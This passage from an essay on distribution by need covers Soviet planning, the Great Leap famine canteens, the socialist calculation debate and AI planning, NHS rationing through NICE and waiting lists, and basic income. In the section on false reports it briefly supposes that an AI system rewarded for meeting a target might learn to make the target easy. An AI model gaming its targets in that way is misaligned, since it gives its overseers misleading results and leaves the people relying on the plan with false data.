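| Electricity (billion kWh) | 292 | 2,700–3,000 | 1,294 |
| Oil (million tonnes) | 148 | 690–710 | 603 |
| Meat (million tonnes) | 8.7 | 30–32 | 15.1 |
| Milk (million tonnes) | 61.7 | 170–180 | 90.9 |

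Heavy industry grew a great deal, but farming did much worse. Frankland (1983), in *Communism's many broken promises embarrass Andropov*, reported from Moscow that farm output had risen by half, when the programme had promised three and a half times as much. The working week was still about 40 hours. According to Multinational Monitor (1980), consumption per person was less than a third of the American level. The plan had required industrial productivity to grow by 7 per cent a year in the 1960s and nearly 8 per cent in the 1970s, up from 6.5 per cent in the years before. The CIA's *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* called this "over optimistic" at the time.

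Education and medical treatment stayed free, and rents took only a few per cent of a family's income, though people could wait years for a flat. Free transport and free meals at work never arrived. The government instead kept the prices of most goods low, and found them hard to change. When it raised the price of meat and butter in June 1962, workers in Novocherkassk went on strike, and troops killed more than twenty people. Meat prices in state shops then hardly moved until 1991, while wages rose, so shoppers could afford more meat than the shops had to sell. Multinational Monitor described shortages, queues and black markets as standard features of everyday life.

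Planners also had to decide what people needed. They worked from "scientifically grounded norms", which Fokin and colleagues describe. The average person was to go from eating 32 kilograms of meat a year in 1958 to 85 by 1975, and from 10 kilograms of fruit to 106 by 1980, while eating less bread and fewer potatoes. A single bundle of goods could not suit people of different ages, regions and tastes, or allow for changing tastes. The planners themselves were unsure what people would need, and planned both for most families to own a washing machine and for public laundries, dry cleaners and canteens to grow sevenfold.

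By 1981 Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, had proposed rewriting the programme. Yuri Andropov, who followed him, admitted in 1983 that it contained "elements of detachment from reality". Sandle (2005) writes in *Drafting the Third Party Programme* that the authorities withdrew it from circulation so that people could not compare it with their lives. Frankland, however, found it still in print in 1983. The party issued a revised version in 1986.

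This history does not refute the needs principle, because the Soviet Union never had the plenty its leaders thought the principle required. It is stronger evidence against their belief that a planned economy could produce that plenty on schedule.

### Free meals in the Great Leap Forward

China had already introduced free meals in 1958, during Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, when its leaders merged villages into people's communes with communal canteens. The communes took over families' entire grain rations and private plots, and generally forbade cooking at home. That autumn, after a good harvest, many canteens let people eat as much as they liked.

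A famine began within months. Estimates of deaths between 1958 and 1962 range from about 16.5 million to 30 million, and some are higher.

Suppose a village of 500 people has 90 tonnes of grain left after the state has taken its share. If everyone eats half a kilogram a day, the grain lasts 360 days. If free meals raise that to three quarters of a kilogram, it lasts 240 days. A villager who eats less saves almost nothing for himself, because the other 499 share what he leaves. But if the state takes another 30 tonnes, the grain also lasts only 240 days, even if everyone still eats half a kilogram a day. Historians have to work out how much of the hunger came from each cause.

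Chang and Wen (1997), in *Communal Dining and the Chinese Famine of 1958-1961*, treat the canteens as central to explaining the famine. Liu and Wen, in *Revisiting the Causes of China's Great Leap Famine after 50 Years*, go further and call them the main cause of its start, worsening and end. Their argument relies largely on timing. Canteens spread in 1958, began to break up in 1959, returned under political pressure later that year and closed suddenly in 1961. Liu, Wen and Wei (2014), in *Communal dining system and the puzzle of the Great Leap Famine*, point out that a simple shortage of grain cannot explain why the famine started after a good harvest and ended in 1961, when rural people had less grain per head than in any other year. They compare 25 provinces between 1958 and 1962 to test the part that compulsory dining played.

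The timing is less conclusive than it looks, because other policies changed in the same years. Local officials had exaggerated the 1958 harvest, and the government at first announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the real figure was about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, partly because the Great Leap had moved farm workers into industry and construction, and the state took some 67 million of it. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015) that, in the famine years, death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person. They argue that this happened because the state based its grain quotas on expected harvests and did not lower them when crops failed. In 1961, as the canteens closed, the government also took less grain, imported some and gave families back their plots.

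Comparing provinces does not fully solve the problem either, because the leaders who pushed canteens hardest were often the ones who exaggerated harvests and handed over the most grain. Overeating can explain why food ran short so soon after a good harvest, but not the deaths of 1960, when canteens were serving thin gruel. By then the canteens did harm because families could not opt out and had no food of their own to fall back on. Procurement probably explains more of the deaths overall, but the canteens still show what can happen when a government stops pricing and rationing a scarce good. Khrushchev may well have had China in mind when he warned against doing so.

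### Mises, Lange and Hayek

Economists had been arguing since 1920 about whether planners could run an economy even in principle. That year the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government could not work out what anything really cost. Suppose engineers can build a bridge with 1,000 tonnes of steel, or with 600 tonnes and 200,000 more hours of work. In a market economy they compare prices. If the state owns all the steelworks, mines and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so these capital goods have no market prices and planners have no sensible way to weigh tonnes against hours. Mises accepted that people under socialism could still trade consumer goods.

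The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the missing prices by trial and error. It would announce prices for goods such as steel and tell managers to produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. If managers asked for 12 million tonnes of steel and the country had only 10 million, the board would raise the price until demand matched supply. Consumers would go on spending their wages as they chose. Lange claimed that markets find prices in much the same way.

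Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), a student of Mises, answered that the board would never have the information it needed. His 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* describes "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is travelling half-empty or which warehouse has spare stock. Much of it would be out of date by the time anyone could report it, and people cannot put some of it into words. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

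### What the planner has to compute

Leonid Kantorovich (1912–1986), a Soviet mathematician, found a way to derive prices for capital goods without a market. A plywood trust in Leningrad had asked him how best to divide its timber among its machines. In response, in 1939, he developed what is now called linear programming, a method of finding the best plan when resources are limited. He shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

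Imagine an economy that makes only beds and bicycles and has 120 units of steel and 120 hours of work.

| | Steel | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bed | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| One bicycle | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the planner makes *x* beds and *y* bicycles, the task is to make 5*x* + 4*y* as large as possible, while

2*x* + *y* ≤ 120 (steel) and *x* + 2*y* ≤ 120 (hours).

A plan to make only beds runs out of steel after 60 beds, which are worth 300. A plan to make only bicycles yields 60, worth 240. The best plan is to make 40 of each, which uses everything available and is worth 360.

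If the planner finds three more units of steel, the best plan becomes 42 beds and 39 bicycles, worth 366, so each extra unit of steel adds 2. An extra hour of work adds 1. These amounts are called shadow prices, and they measure how much one more unit of a resource would improve the best plan. The planner can use them to answer the kind of question Mises posed with the bridge. If someone designs a bed that needs 1 unit of steel and 2.5 hours, it uses resources worth 4.5, while the old design uses resources worth 5.

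So a planner can have meaningful prices for steel even though nobody trades it. But the planner must already know the stock of each resource, the recipe for each product and the value of each product, because the calculation can't supply them. Different values can change the best plan. If a bicycle were worth 12, for example, the best plan would be to make 60 bicycles and no beds.

### Whether computers have settled it

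For a long time, just doing the arithmetic for a planned economy looked impossible. Mises Wire's *Will Artificial Intelligence Create a Socialist Paradise?* repeats a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that, even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to work out a complete and consistent plan for one year.

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that this obstacle had gone. For an economy with 10 million products, the textbook way to work out how much of each to produce takes roughly the cube of that number of steps, or 10²¹. But most products, like a bicycle, directly use perhaps a few hundred others, such as steel and rubber. With 300 direct inputs for each product, a computer has 3 billion figures to work through, and it can get close to the answer by going over them a few dozen times. A good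 laptop could now do that in minutes. Choosing the best among many possible ways to make each product is harder, but large computers can handle problems with many millions of variables.

Cockshott and Cottrell are therefore right about computation. They also proposed a way to find out what people want. Workers would receive tokens for hours worked, much like Marx's certificates, and spend them in shops. If shoppers would pay 12 hours' worth of tokens for a bicycle that took 10 hours to make, planners would order more bicycles. This is close to Lange's method, and it works only as long as people pay for things.

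Recent arguments about AI focus more on information than on arithmetic. Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument, and APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) reports that the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu has suggested that AI might undermine the strongest case against central planning. In the most developed version, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection by turning local knowledge into data that can be transmitted and by letting a single decision-maker process far more of that data.

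Their model compares a headquarters that owns all the assets of, say, a chain of cafés with local managers who own their own. Two quantities decide the matter. One, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort achieves when headquarters coordinates all the assets. The other, α, is the share of a café's results that a manager could achieve without headquarters. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only *K* of them, central ownership is certain to be better if

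λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of 50, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.4. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, coordination only has to multiply it by more than 1.2.

Retailing fits this prediction. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough, call in extra staff or hand out free samples. Walmart's central managers have long decided what each shop stocks. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today, though the rise also has other causes.

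A giant retailer is still a poor model for a whole economy. Walmart buys lorries and shelving at prices that other firms' bids help to set, and it can see what its competitors charge. A national planner would have no outside prices to copy. *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, a 2026 article from FEE, an American free-market foundation, objects that algorithms need meaningful economic information to exist already. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* goes further, arguing that the data do not exist unless people buy and sell the means of production in free markets. Kantorovich's shadow prices show that this claim is too strong, because a planner can use them to calculate what steel is worth in its best use without a steel market, provided that the data on production methods are accurate and someone has thought of the best use.

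### Unspoken knowledge, false reports and new ideas

Some of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is now easy to collect. A tracking system can find a half-empty lorry, and AI can learn from recordings of skilled workers things they could not explain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that rare cases remain difficult because there is little data on them, and that local control still makes sense where a decision cannot wait for a signal to travel. They expect these exceptions to matter less as AI improves. Hayek's argument from unspoken knowledge is weaker than it was in 1945 and will probably keep weakening.

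False information is harder to deal with. In the example above, suppose the manager of the bed factory reports that a bed needs 3 units of steel when it really needs 2, to keep some in reserve. The computer now recommends 24 beds and 48 bicycles, worth 312, while the true best plan is worth 360. The manager is left with 24 units of steel that the planner does not know about. A faster computer would recommend the same plan because it would use the same false figure. *Artificial intelligence and economic planning* argues that planners, programmers and ordinary participants all have incentives that would bias the data in this way.

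Machines might reduce false reporting. Sensors could weigh the steel, and satellite images would have exposed China's inflated harvest figures in 1958. If AI systems ran the factories, no manager would have a bonus at stake. But an AI system rewarded for meeting a target may also learn to make the target easy, so full automation would not guarantee honest reports.

New products pose a different problem, because no database records demand for something that doesn't exist yet. Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that abolishing the market removes entrepreneurs, whose initiative drives the allocation of resources, and that neither AI nor careful planning can replace them. Soviet experience supports part of this argument. Andropov complained that the system often punished factory managers who innovated, and Fokin and colleagues describe Soviet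 civilian technology as largely imitation.

It is less clear that only a market can provide initiative. A planner could set aside resources for rival teams of people or AI systems, let each try its own idea and expand the ones that users liked. But an idea that the planner thought foolish would have no independent source of money. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that even an economy run entirely by machines might leave many decisions to separate AI systems. People could therefore still debate whether to use a plan or a market after they had stopped doing the work.

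Better information also helps only if leaders act on it. In July 1959 the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap. Mao dismissed him, officials who had been letting canteens close reopened them, and the worst year of the famine followed. No advance in computing would have changed Mao's decision. A government that directed all production through one AI system would also be harder to oppose, because its critics would depend on it for food and housing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that economic centralisation can concentrate political power. This seems the strongest of the objections, and it applies equally to a private company that came to control most production.

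### Knowing what people need

Planning production and finding out what people need are separate problems, and abundance makes the first much easier. In the example of beds and bicycles, suppose that 60 people have no bed and 30 need a bicycle to get to work. Meeting all these needs takes 150 units of steel and 120 hours of work. There are only 120 units of steel, so the planner has to decide whether a bed matters more than a bicycle. If better machines halve the steel and work that each item requires, meeting the same needs takes 75 units of steel and 60 hours. The planner can then give everyone what they need without comparing the two goods.

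That is sufficient plenty, and it removes much of the difficulty that Mises and Hayek described, at least for these goods. But the planner still has to know that the numbers are 60 and 30. Soviet norms supplied such numbers by treating everyone as average. Cockshott and Cottrell's tokens show what people will give up for a good, which is informative only if they have similar amounts to spend. A free good provides no such evidence, because people give up no tokens to get it.

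AI could estimate needs from what people take, how they live and what they tell it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig observe that such predictions work less well for people with unusual preferences, whom an average also serves worst. What people take can also be misleading. Soviet bread was so cheap that households fed it to their pigs, and in 1956 the government issued a decree against the practice. A system that measured need by the amount of bread leaving the shops would have ordered more bread. To find out how much people needed, it would have had to monitor their homes or ask them, and families who fed bread to their pigs would have had good reason to lie.

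## Health care by need: how a free service decides who gets what

Soviet households could buy as much cheap bread as the shop had, even to feed to their pigs, but patients can get a free hip replacement from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) only if a doctor agrees that they need one. The NHS has treated patients according to clinical need since 1948. Most of its money comes from general taxation, so people with higher incomes pay more. England charges many adults for prescriptions, dentistry and spectacles, but seeing a GP (a family doctor) or staying in hospital is free.

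The service applies the needs principle only to health care, within a capitalist economy. Its doctors and nurses still work for wages, and people with enough money can pay for private treatment. It has never been able to treat everyone at once, so it has had to find ways to measure need and decide who goes first.

### Dividing the money and ordering the queue

NHS England uses a formula to divide most of the local budget between areas. The formula starts with the number of people registered with GPs, then adjusts for their age and health and the local cost of wages and buildings.

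Suppose a younger person needs £1,000 of care a year and a person over 75 needs £4,000. A city has 95,000 younger people and 5,000 older ones, so it needs £115 million. A seaside town of the same size has 20,000 older people and needs £160 million. If only £220 million is available, the formula gives each place 80 per cent of what it needs, or £92 million and £128 million. Equal budgets of £110 million would cover 96 per cent of the city's needs and only 69 per cent of the town's. The formula applies the rule Gilabert proposed for times of scarcity, that everyone gets the same fraction of what they need.

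The statisticians estimate what each kind of person needs largely from the care that similar people used in the past. People who rarely see a doctor therefore look healthier than they are. To correct for this, the formula gives extra money to areas where more people die early from causes that good care could have prevented.

Hospital staff decide the order of treatment by need. Many emergency departments use the Manchester Triage System, in which nurses sort patients by their symptoms into five groups, from those who need a doctor immediately to those who can safely wait four hours. Surgeons sort patients for planned operations by how long each can wait, and those with similar urgency are mostly treated in order of arrival. Waiting reduces demand, as prices do elsewhere, because some people give up or go private. In the official statistics, a wait ends when the patient starts treatment, declines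 it or dies.

### The price of a year of health

A separate body, NICE (the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence), decides which new medicines the NHS should fund. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, as do two years at half quality. To measure quality, researchers ask patients about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. They convert the answers into a score, using a scale based on how members of the public rated different states of health.

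NICE then divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings. For two decades it normally recommended treatments that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and rejected those above £30,000. For treatments in between, its committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug was, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026). In April 2026 the thresholds rose to £25,000 and £35,000.

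Imagine that a health service has £1.2 million left to spend on either a cancer drug or an operation for chronic back pain.

| | Cancer drug | Back operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per patient | £20,000 | £24,000 |
| QALYs gained per patient | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost per QALY | £40,000 | £24,000 |
| Patients treated for £1.2 million | 60 | 50 |
| Total QALYs gained | 30 | 50 |

By this test the service should pay for the operation, although the drug would help ten more people.

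NICE usually compares each treatment with the threshold, rather than comparing treatments in pairs like this. The threshold is supposed to reflect what the NHS could otherwise do with the money, but it may be much too high for that. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost Effectiveness Threshold* (2015) that the NHS gained an extra QALY for about every £13,000 it spent. If so, spending £1.2 million on the operation would gain 50 QALYs for patients the committee can identify, while other patients, whom nobody can identify, would lose about 90.

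The government raised the threshold as part of a trade deal that spares British medicines from American tariffs. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, supports letting ministers set the figure, but in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* it also asks whether there was any evidence for the new numbers and whether higher spending on medicines will crowd out other care. Norman Geras thought that social norms would have to settle what counts as a reasonable need, but in this case a trade negotiation helped to settle it.

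NICE rarely rejects a treatment outright. It recommends 91 per cent of those it evaluates, and expects the new threshold to add three to five medicines a year. Rationing affects far more patients through long waits than through refusals.

### The sickest patient or the one who would gain most

Carol could have the cancer drug and David the back operation. Healthy people of their age can expect another 12 QALYs. Carol can expect half a QALY without the drug and one with it. David can expect nine without the operation and ten with it.

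Carol needs treatment more if need means severity of illness, because she stands to lose almost everything, but David needs it more if need means capacity to benefit, because treatment would do him twice as much good. The health economists Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff defended a version of the second view in *Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care* (1993), defining need as the resources required to exhaust a person's capacity to benefit. By this definition, nobody needs a useless operation, however ill they are. But it also implies that a dying person whom medicine can barely help needs very little, which is not how most people use the word.

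NICE compromises by giving extra weight to QALYs for severely ill patients. Analysts measure severity by calculating how many QALYs patients will lose under current care compared with other people of the same age and sex, both as a number and as a proportion (Wailoo, 2024, *Technical Support Document 23*).

| Weight | Proportion of QALYs lost | Number of QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 85% | Under 12 |
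| 1.2 | 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 95% | At least 18 |

If the two measures give different weights, the patient gets the higher one. Carol loses 11.5 QALYs, too few to count as severe, but that is 96 per cent of what she could have expected, so her weight is 1.7. David loses a quarter of what he could have expected and has a weight of 1. The cancer drug's 30 QALYs now count as 51, against 50 for the operation, so the choice narrowly reverses. Without the proportional measure, older people could rarely qualify for a higher weight, because they have fewer years to lose.

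The weight also depends on technical choices such as discounting. Wailoo describes 20-year-olds who could expect 60 QALYs in good health but will have only 25 because of a disease. A loss of 35 QALYs would qualify for the top weight. But NICE counts each future year for 3.5 per cent less than the one before, which reduces the loss to about 13 QALYs and the weight to 1.2.

The public seems to care more about severity than NICE does. According to OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, people give priority at much lower levels of severity and value health gains more at almost every level. NICE also changed how it scores quality of life in August 2026. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, says the change tends to favour treatments that extend life over those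 that only improve it. That could make David's operation harder to justify, even though his back and the surgery are the same as before.

Some of NICE's exceptions have little to do with need on either definition. For ultra-rare diseases it can accept £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies find it hard to develop medicines for so few people. This higher limit does not apply to an equally ill patient with a common disease.

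The NHS already uses an algorithm to make this kind of judgement for liver transplants. Since 2018 it has offered many donated livers to the patient with the highest "transplant benefit score", which estimates how much longer each person would live with a transplant than without one. The estimate covers only five years. Someone who might gain 40 years can therefore get credit for no more than five, as Arvind Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 essay, *Does the UK's Liver Transplant Matching Algorithm Systematically Exclude Younger Patients?* Better predictions would not correct this, because the five-year limit is part of what the designers chose to measure.

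### How much more people use when care is free

After 1948 Britons ordered so many free dentures and spectacles that in 1951 the government began charging for them. Some of that demand came from people who had already needed treatment but could not afford it, though nobody could say how much.

The best evidence on the question comes from an experiment in the United States. Between 1974 and 1982 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned about 2,000 families in six places to different insurance plans. The families included some 5,800 people, all under 62 when they joined. One plan made care free, and others charged families 25, 50 or 95 per cent of each bill until they reached a yearly limit of at most $1,000. Willard Manning, Joseph Newhouse and colleagues reported the results in *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care* (1987).

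| Family's share of the bill | Visits per person per year | People who used any care | Spending per person (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 86.8% | 749 |
| 25% | 3.33 | 78.8% | 634 |
| 50% | 3.03 | 77.2% | 674 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 67.7% | 518 |

Free care raised spending by 45 per cent compared with the 95 per cent plan. Average spending under the 50 per cent plan looks unusually high because a few expensive hospital stays raised it.

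The additional care made little measurable difference to the average adult's health. Robert Brook and colleagues found in *Does Free Care Improve Adults' Health?* (1983) that the care improved eyesight among people who saw poorly and lowered blood pressure among poorer people with hypertension. Supporters of charges conclude that free care encourages people to use services that do them little good, and that a service could charge most patients and exempt those who are poor or very ill. But patients are not good at telling which care they need. In the same experiment, charges deterred people from effective treatments about as much as from ineffective ones.

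The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Aviva Aron-Dine, Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein (2013), in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, note that 88 per cent of families offered free care completed the experiment, compared with 63 per cent of those offered the 95 per cent plan. If families who expected large bills were more likely to drop out of the plans that charged, the table exaggerates the effect of price. They still conclude that price affects how much care people use.

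The increase was limited, which matters for the needs principle. People with free care went to the doctor less than five times a year on average. Medical treatment takes time and often hurts, and few people want an operation they don't need. But the families in RAND's experiment were a small fraction of the patients in each town, so local doctors could fit them in. When a whole country makes care free, it has to train more doctors or let people wait.

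### The waiting list in 2026

At the end of June 2026, England's waiting list for planned hospital treatment had 7.3 million entries. Some people were waiting for more than one treatment, so the list represented about 6.2 million people, or more than one in ten of the population. In 105,711 cases the wait had lasted over a year, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026). By August the list had grown to 7.37 million, according to Turner (2026) in *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*. In Wales, which runs its own service, 563,500 people were waiting in September, according to Mansfield (2026) in *NHS waiting list rises for sixth month in a row*.

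Patients in England have a right to start treatment within 18 weeks, and the standard is that 92 per cent of patients on the waiting list should have waited no longer than that.

| | Median wait so far (weeks) | Waiting 18 weeks or less |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 14.3 | 57.2% |
| March 2013 | 5.5 | 94.2% |
| March 2019 | 6.9 | 86.3% |
| March 2024 | 14.9 | 57.2% |
| June 2026 | 11.9 | 65.8% |

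Hospital care was free throughout, so the lack of prices alone cannot explain the long waits. In the 2000s the government increased health spending rapidly and pressed hospitals hard to meet targets. Spending then grew more slowly, and according to The King's Fund, the service last met the standard in September 2015, well before the pandemic made waits much longer.

The recent improvement may not last. The Health Foundation, a think tank, projects that on current trends it will take 35 weeks to treat 92 per cent of patients in 2029 (Kirby, 2026, *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*). One reason is that doctors are referring more people.

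The waiting list is also an imperfect record of need. Many entries leave it in ways that the monthly figures do not capture. In June 2026 hospitals added 1.97 million entries and completed 1.66 million. A gap that size every month would add more than three million entries a year, but because of these other removals the list was 95,545 entries shorter than a year before. Waits also depend on which specialists are available. In oral surgery, 55 per cent of patients had waited 18 weeks or less, compared with 83 per cent in medicine for the elderly.

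### What cheap diagnosis would relieve

In December 2025, 1.74 million people in England were waiting for a diagnostic test, up from 1 million six years earlier, according to NHS Providers, which represents hospital trusts. AI could shorten part of this wait by saving specialists' time. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists using AI had 44 per cent less reading to do than those without it and detected 29 per cent more breast cancers, though some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm.

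Faster diagnosis would also improve the order of the queue, since a hospital can't give priority to a cancer it hasn't found. But a diagnosis is useful mainly if treatment follows. Suppose GPs refer 100 people a week to a hospital that can scan 80 and operate on 35. If 40 per cent of those scanned need surgery, the surgeons can treat all 32 of them, and the only queue is for scans. If AI allows the hospital to scan all 100, 40 people need surgery each week and the queue for operations grows by five a week.

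England shows signs of a similar bottleneck. In the year to June 2026, hospitals completed 4.1 per cent more cases per working day without admitting the patient, but 2.4 per cent fewer with an admission. Only 70.7 per cent of cancer patients started treatment within 62 days in September. EconoTimes' *NHS England's 62-Day Cancer Treatment Rate Falls to 70.7%* (2026) cites a radiotherapy charity that blames shortages of staff and equipment. Cheap diagnosis might also bring in more patients, as free care did in the RAND experiment.

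### What cheap drugs would relieve, and what would stay rationed

New drugs can remove the need to queue for some treatments. Many people with stomach ulcers once needed surgery, and now most need only tablets. AI has begun to produce drugs that might bring similar changes for other diseases. Zuojun Xu and colleagues (2025) tested rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI had helped to choose its biological target and design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, and larger ones will still take years because researchers have to wait to see how patients' lungs change.

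AI could make drugs cheaper to discover without making them cheaper to buy. Suppose a new drug costs £1,000 per patient to make and adds one QALY. While a patent keeps rivals out, the company can charge £30,000, which is still within NICE's range, whatever it spent on research. At that price, the NHS could treat 40 people with £1.2 million. If AI helped several companies find equally good drugs and competition pushed the price down to £1,000, the NHS could treat 1,200 people with the same money. The amount of rationing left would depend on who owned the discoveries as well as how many there were.

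If robots could also perform surgery and nurse patients, the NHS might have enough of many treatments for everyone who needs them. The need for hip replacements, for example, is limited because each person has only two hips. Donated organs would stay scarce unless someone learned to grow or build them, and so would human company, because machines cannot produce more of it. The demand for a longer life may have no limit. Even after clearing its waiting lists, the NHS could still be offered a treatment that added a year of life for £1 million, and it would have to decide whether everyone who might benefit needed it.

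## Basic income: a proposed road to communism and the evidence from payments

A basic income gives people money and lets them decide what they need, whereas the NHS gives them health care and leaves them to buy their own food and housing. Van Parijs's *Basic Income* defines a basic income as an income that a political community pays to all its members individually, with no means test or work requirement.

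Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher, began arguing for a basic income in 1983. Three years later he and Robert van der Veen, a Dutch political theorist, suggested that it could take a capitalist country to distribution by need. Marx had thought that a society could not change who gets what it produces without changing who owns the means of production, but Van der Veen and Van Parijs thought it could redistribute income while leaving capital in private hands.

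### Communism without common ownership

In *A Capitalist Road to Communism* (1986), van der Veen and Van Parijs define communism by two conditions: everyone's basic needs are met, and nobody's share of output depends on how much they work. Neither condition depends on who owns the factories. A country can also be communist to a degree, depending on how much of its output people receive regardless of their work.

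Most welfare payments do not count towards this total. Unemployment benefit that requires past contributions or a search for work is an indirect wage. The two kinds of payment that do count are top-ups for anyone whose income falls below a minimum and grants that go to everybody, whatever else they have. Van der Veen and Van Parijs thought top-ups would not lead to communism. If the minimum is 1,000 a month, someone who earns 400 receives a top-up of 600. If she earns 500, the top-up falls to 500, so the extra work gains her nothing. The higher the minimum, the more jobs stop being worth taking. With a grant of 1,000 for everyone and a 50 per cent tax on earnings, she would have 1,200 if she earned 400 and 1,250 if she earned 500.

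They expected the grant to change which jobs firms automate. Suppose an abattoir pays its cleaners 12 an hour and a music school pays its piano teachers 20. Once people can live on the grant, nobody has to clean the abattoir, so it may need to offer cleaners 25. Piano teachers who love the work might accept 10. A cleaning machine that costs 18 an hour to run was too expensive before, but now it saves money. Firms pursuing profit would therefore automate the worst jobs first. As productivity grew, the government could keep raising the grant's share of output until wages hardly mattered.

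*Curious Utopias* (Frase, 2013) follows the process to its end, where machines do all the unpleasant work, people do the pleasant work without pay, and they need to buy so little that the grant gradually disappears. Frase admires the idea but notes that it leaves out ecological limits and capitalists' resistance to losing their profits and power. He also points out that "voluntary" work often means unpaid work by women.

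### The largest grant or the largest share

Suppose a government funds the grant with a flat tax on all income and spends the revenue on nothing else. The tax rate then equals the grant's share of output. In the invented figures below, people work less as the tax rises, and basic needs cost 30 per person.

| Tax rate | Output per person | Grant | Output if productivity doubles | Grant if productivity doubles |
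|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| 40% | 90 | 36 | 180 | 72 |
| 60% | 70 | 42 | 140 | 84 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 80 | 64 |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 40 | 36 |

A 60 per cent tax funds the largest grant, which gives a person with no other income 42. Someone who follows Rawls and wants the worst-off to have as much as possible would choose this rate. An 80 per cent tax funds a grant of only 32, but that still covers basic needs, and it distributes a larger share of output without regard to work. Van der Veen and Van Parijs preferred the larger share, as long as the grant covered basic needs.

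Their choice leaves the poorest person with 10 less than she could have had. Output falls from 70 to 40 only because people choose to work less, so they gain free time in return. This fits Marx's view that freedom begins where necessary work ends, but it leaves someone who would rather have the goods worse off.

The tax rates that serve the two goals move further apart as a country gets richer. When productivity doubles, a government that wants the largest grant keeps the tax at 60 per cent and pays everyone 84. If people go on responding to taxes in the same way, it will never raise the tax above that rate, however productive the machines become. A government that wants the largest share can now raise the tax to 90 per cent, where the grant is 36. Voters might well prefer the 84, in which case the country would become rich and fairly equal without ever reaching communism as van der Veen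 and Van Parijs defined it.

### How much a working population can support

Before this can start, an economy must be able to pay a grant that covers basic needs without losing the workers who produce the goods. Van der Veen (1984), in *From contribution to needs*, called this condition weak abundance, a version of sufficient plenty that accounts for how people respond to the payment.

He measured the grant in hours of pay. If the grant is *G* and the hourly wage is *w*, it is worth *d* = *G*/*w* hours, and people work less as *d* rises. Suppose full production requires an average of *l* hours of work per person per year, and *d* is the highest value at which people still supply them. If output per person is *y* and a fraction *a* of it goes to investment, the rest is divided between wages and grants:

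*y*(1 − *a*) = *wl* + *G*, and therefore *G* = *y*(1 − *a*) × *d*/(*d* + *l*).

Suppose an economy needs 1,000 hours of work per person, and people will work that much as long as the grant is worth no more than 500 hours' pay. Grants can then take up to a third of what is left after investment. If output per person is 45,000 and a tenth goes to investment, the grant can be as high as 13,500. That would cover basic needs in a country where they cost 12,000, but not in one where they cost 15,000. Higher productivity raises *y*, and more attractive jobs raise *d*, because people will do them for less money.

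The condition also shows why Marx's third requirement, greater production, depends on his second, that people want to work. The more people enjoy their jobs, the less a society has to produce before it can pay everyone enough to live on.

In this model, however, the state owns the capital and workers' collectives rent it. The 1986 article kept the grant but dropped public ownership.

### Investors who can leave

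The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright thought the proposal could not survive without public ownership. In *Why something like socialism is necessary for the transition*, a reply published alongside the article, he argued that owners would move their capital abroad and so destroy the income that paid for the grant. If an investment earns 10 per cent and the government taxes that return at 80 per cent, the owner keeps 2 per cent, but would keep 7 per cent in a country with a 30 per cent tax.

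A government could try to stop capital from leaving, but Wright thought owners could still pressure it by refusing to invest until it cut the grant. He considered a mixed road, in which the state controls much of investment while firms still seek profit. He judged it economically feasible but politically precarious, and concluded that only socialism would make the grant secure. That conclusion relies on two assumptions he did not defend in the article, that socialism can be democratic and that it can keep productivity growing. He granted that if either was false, the mixed road might be the only one available.

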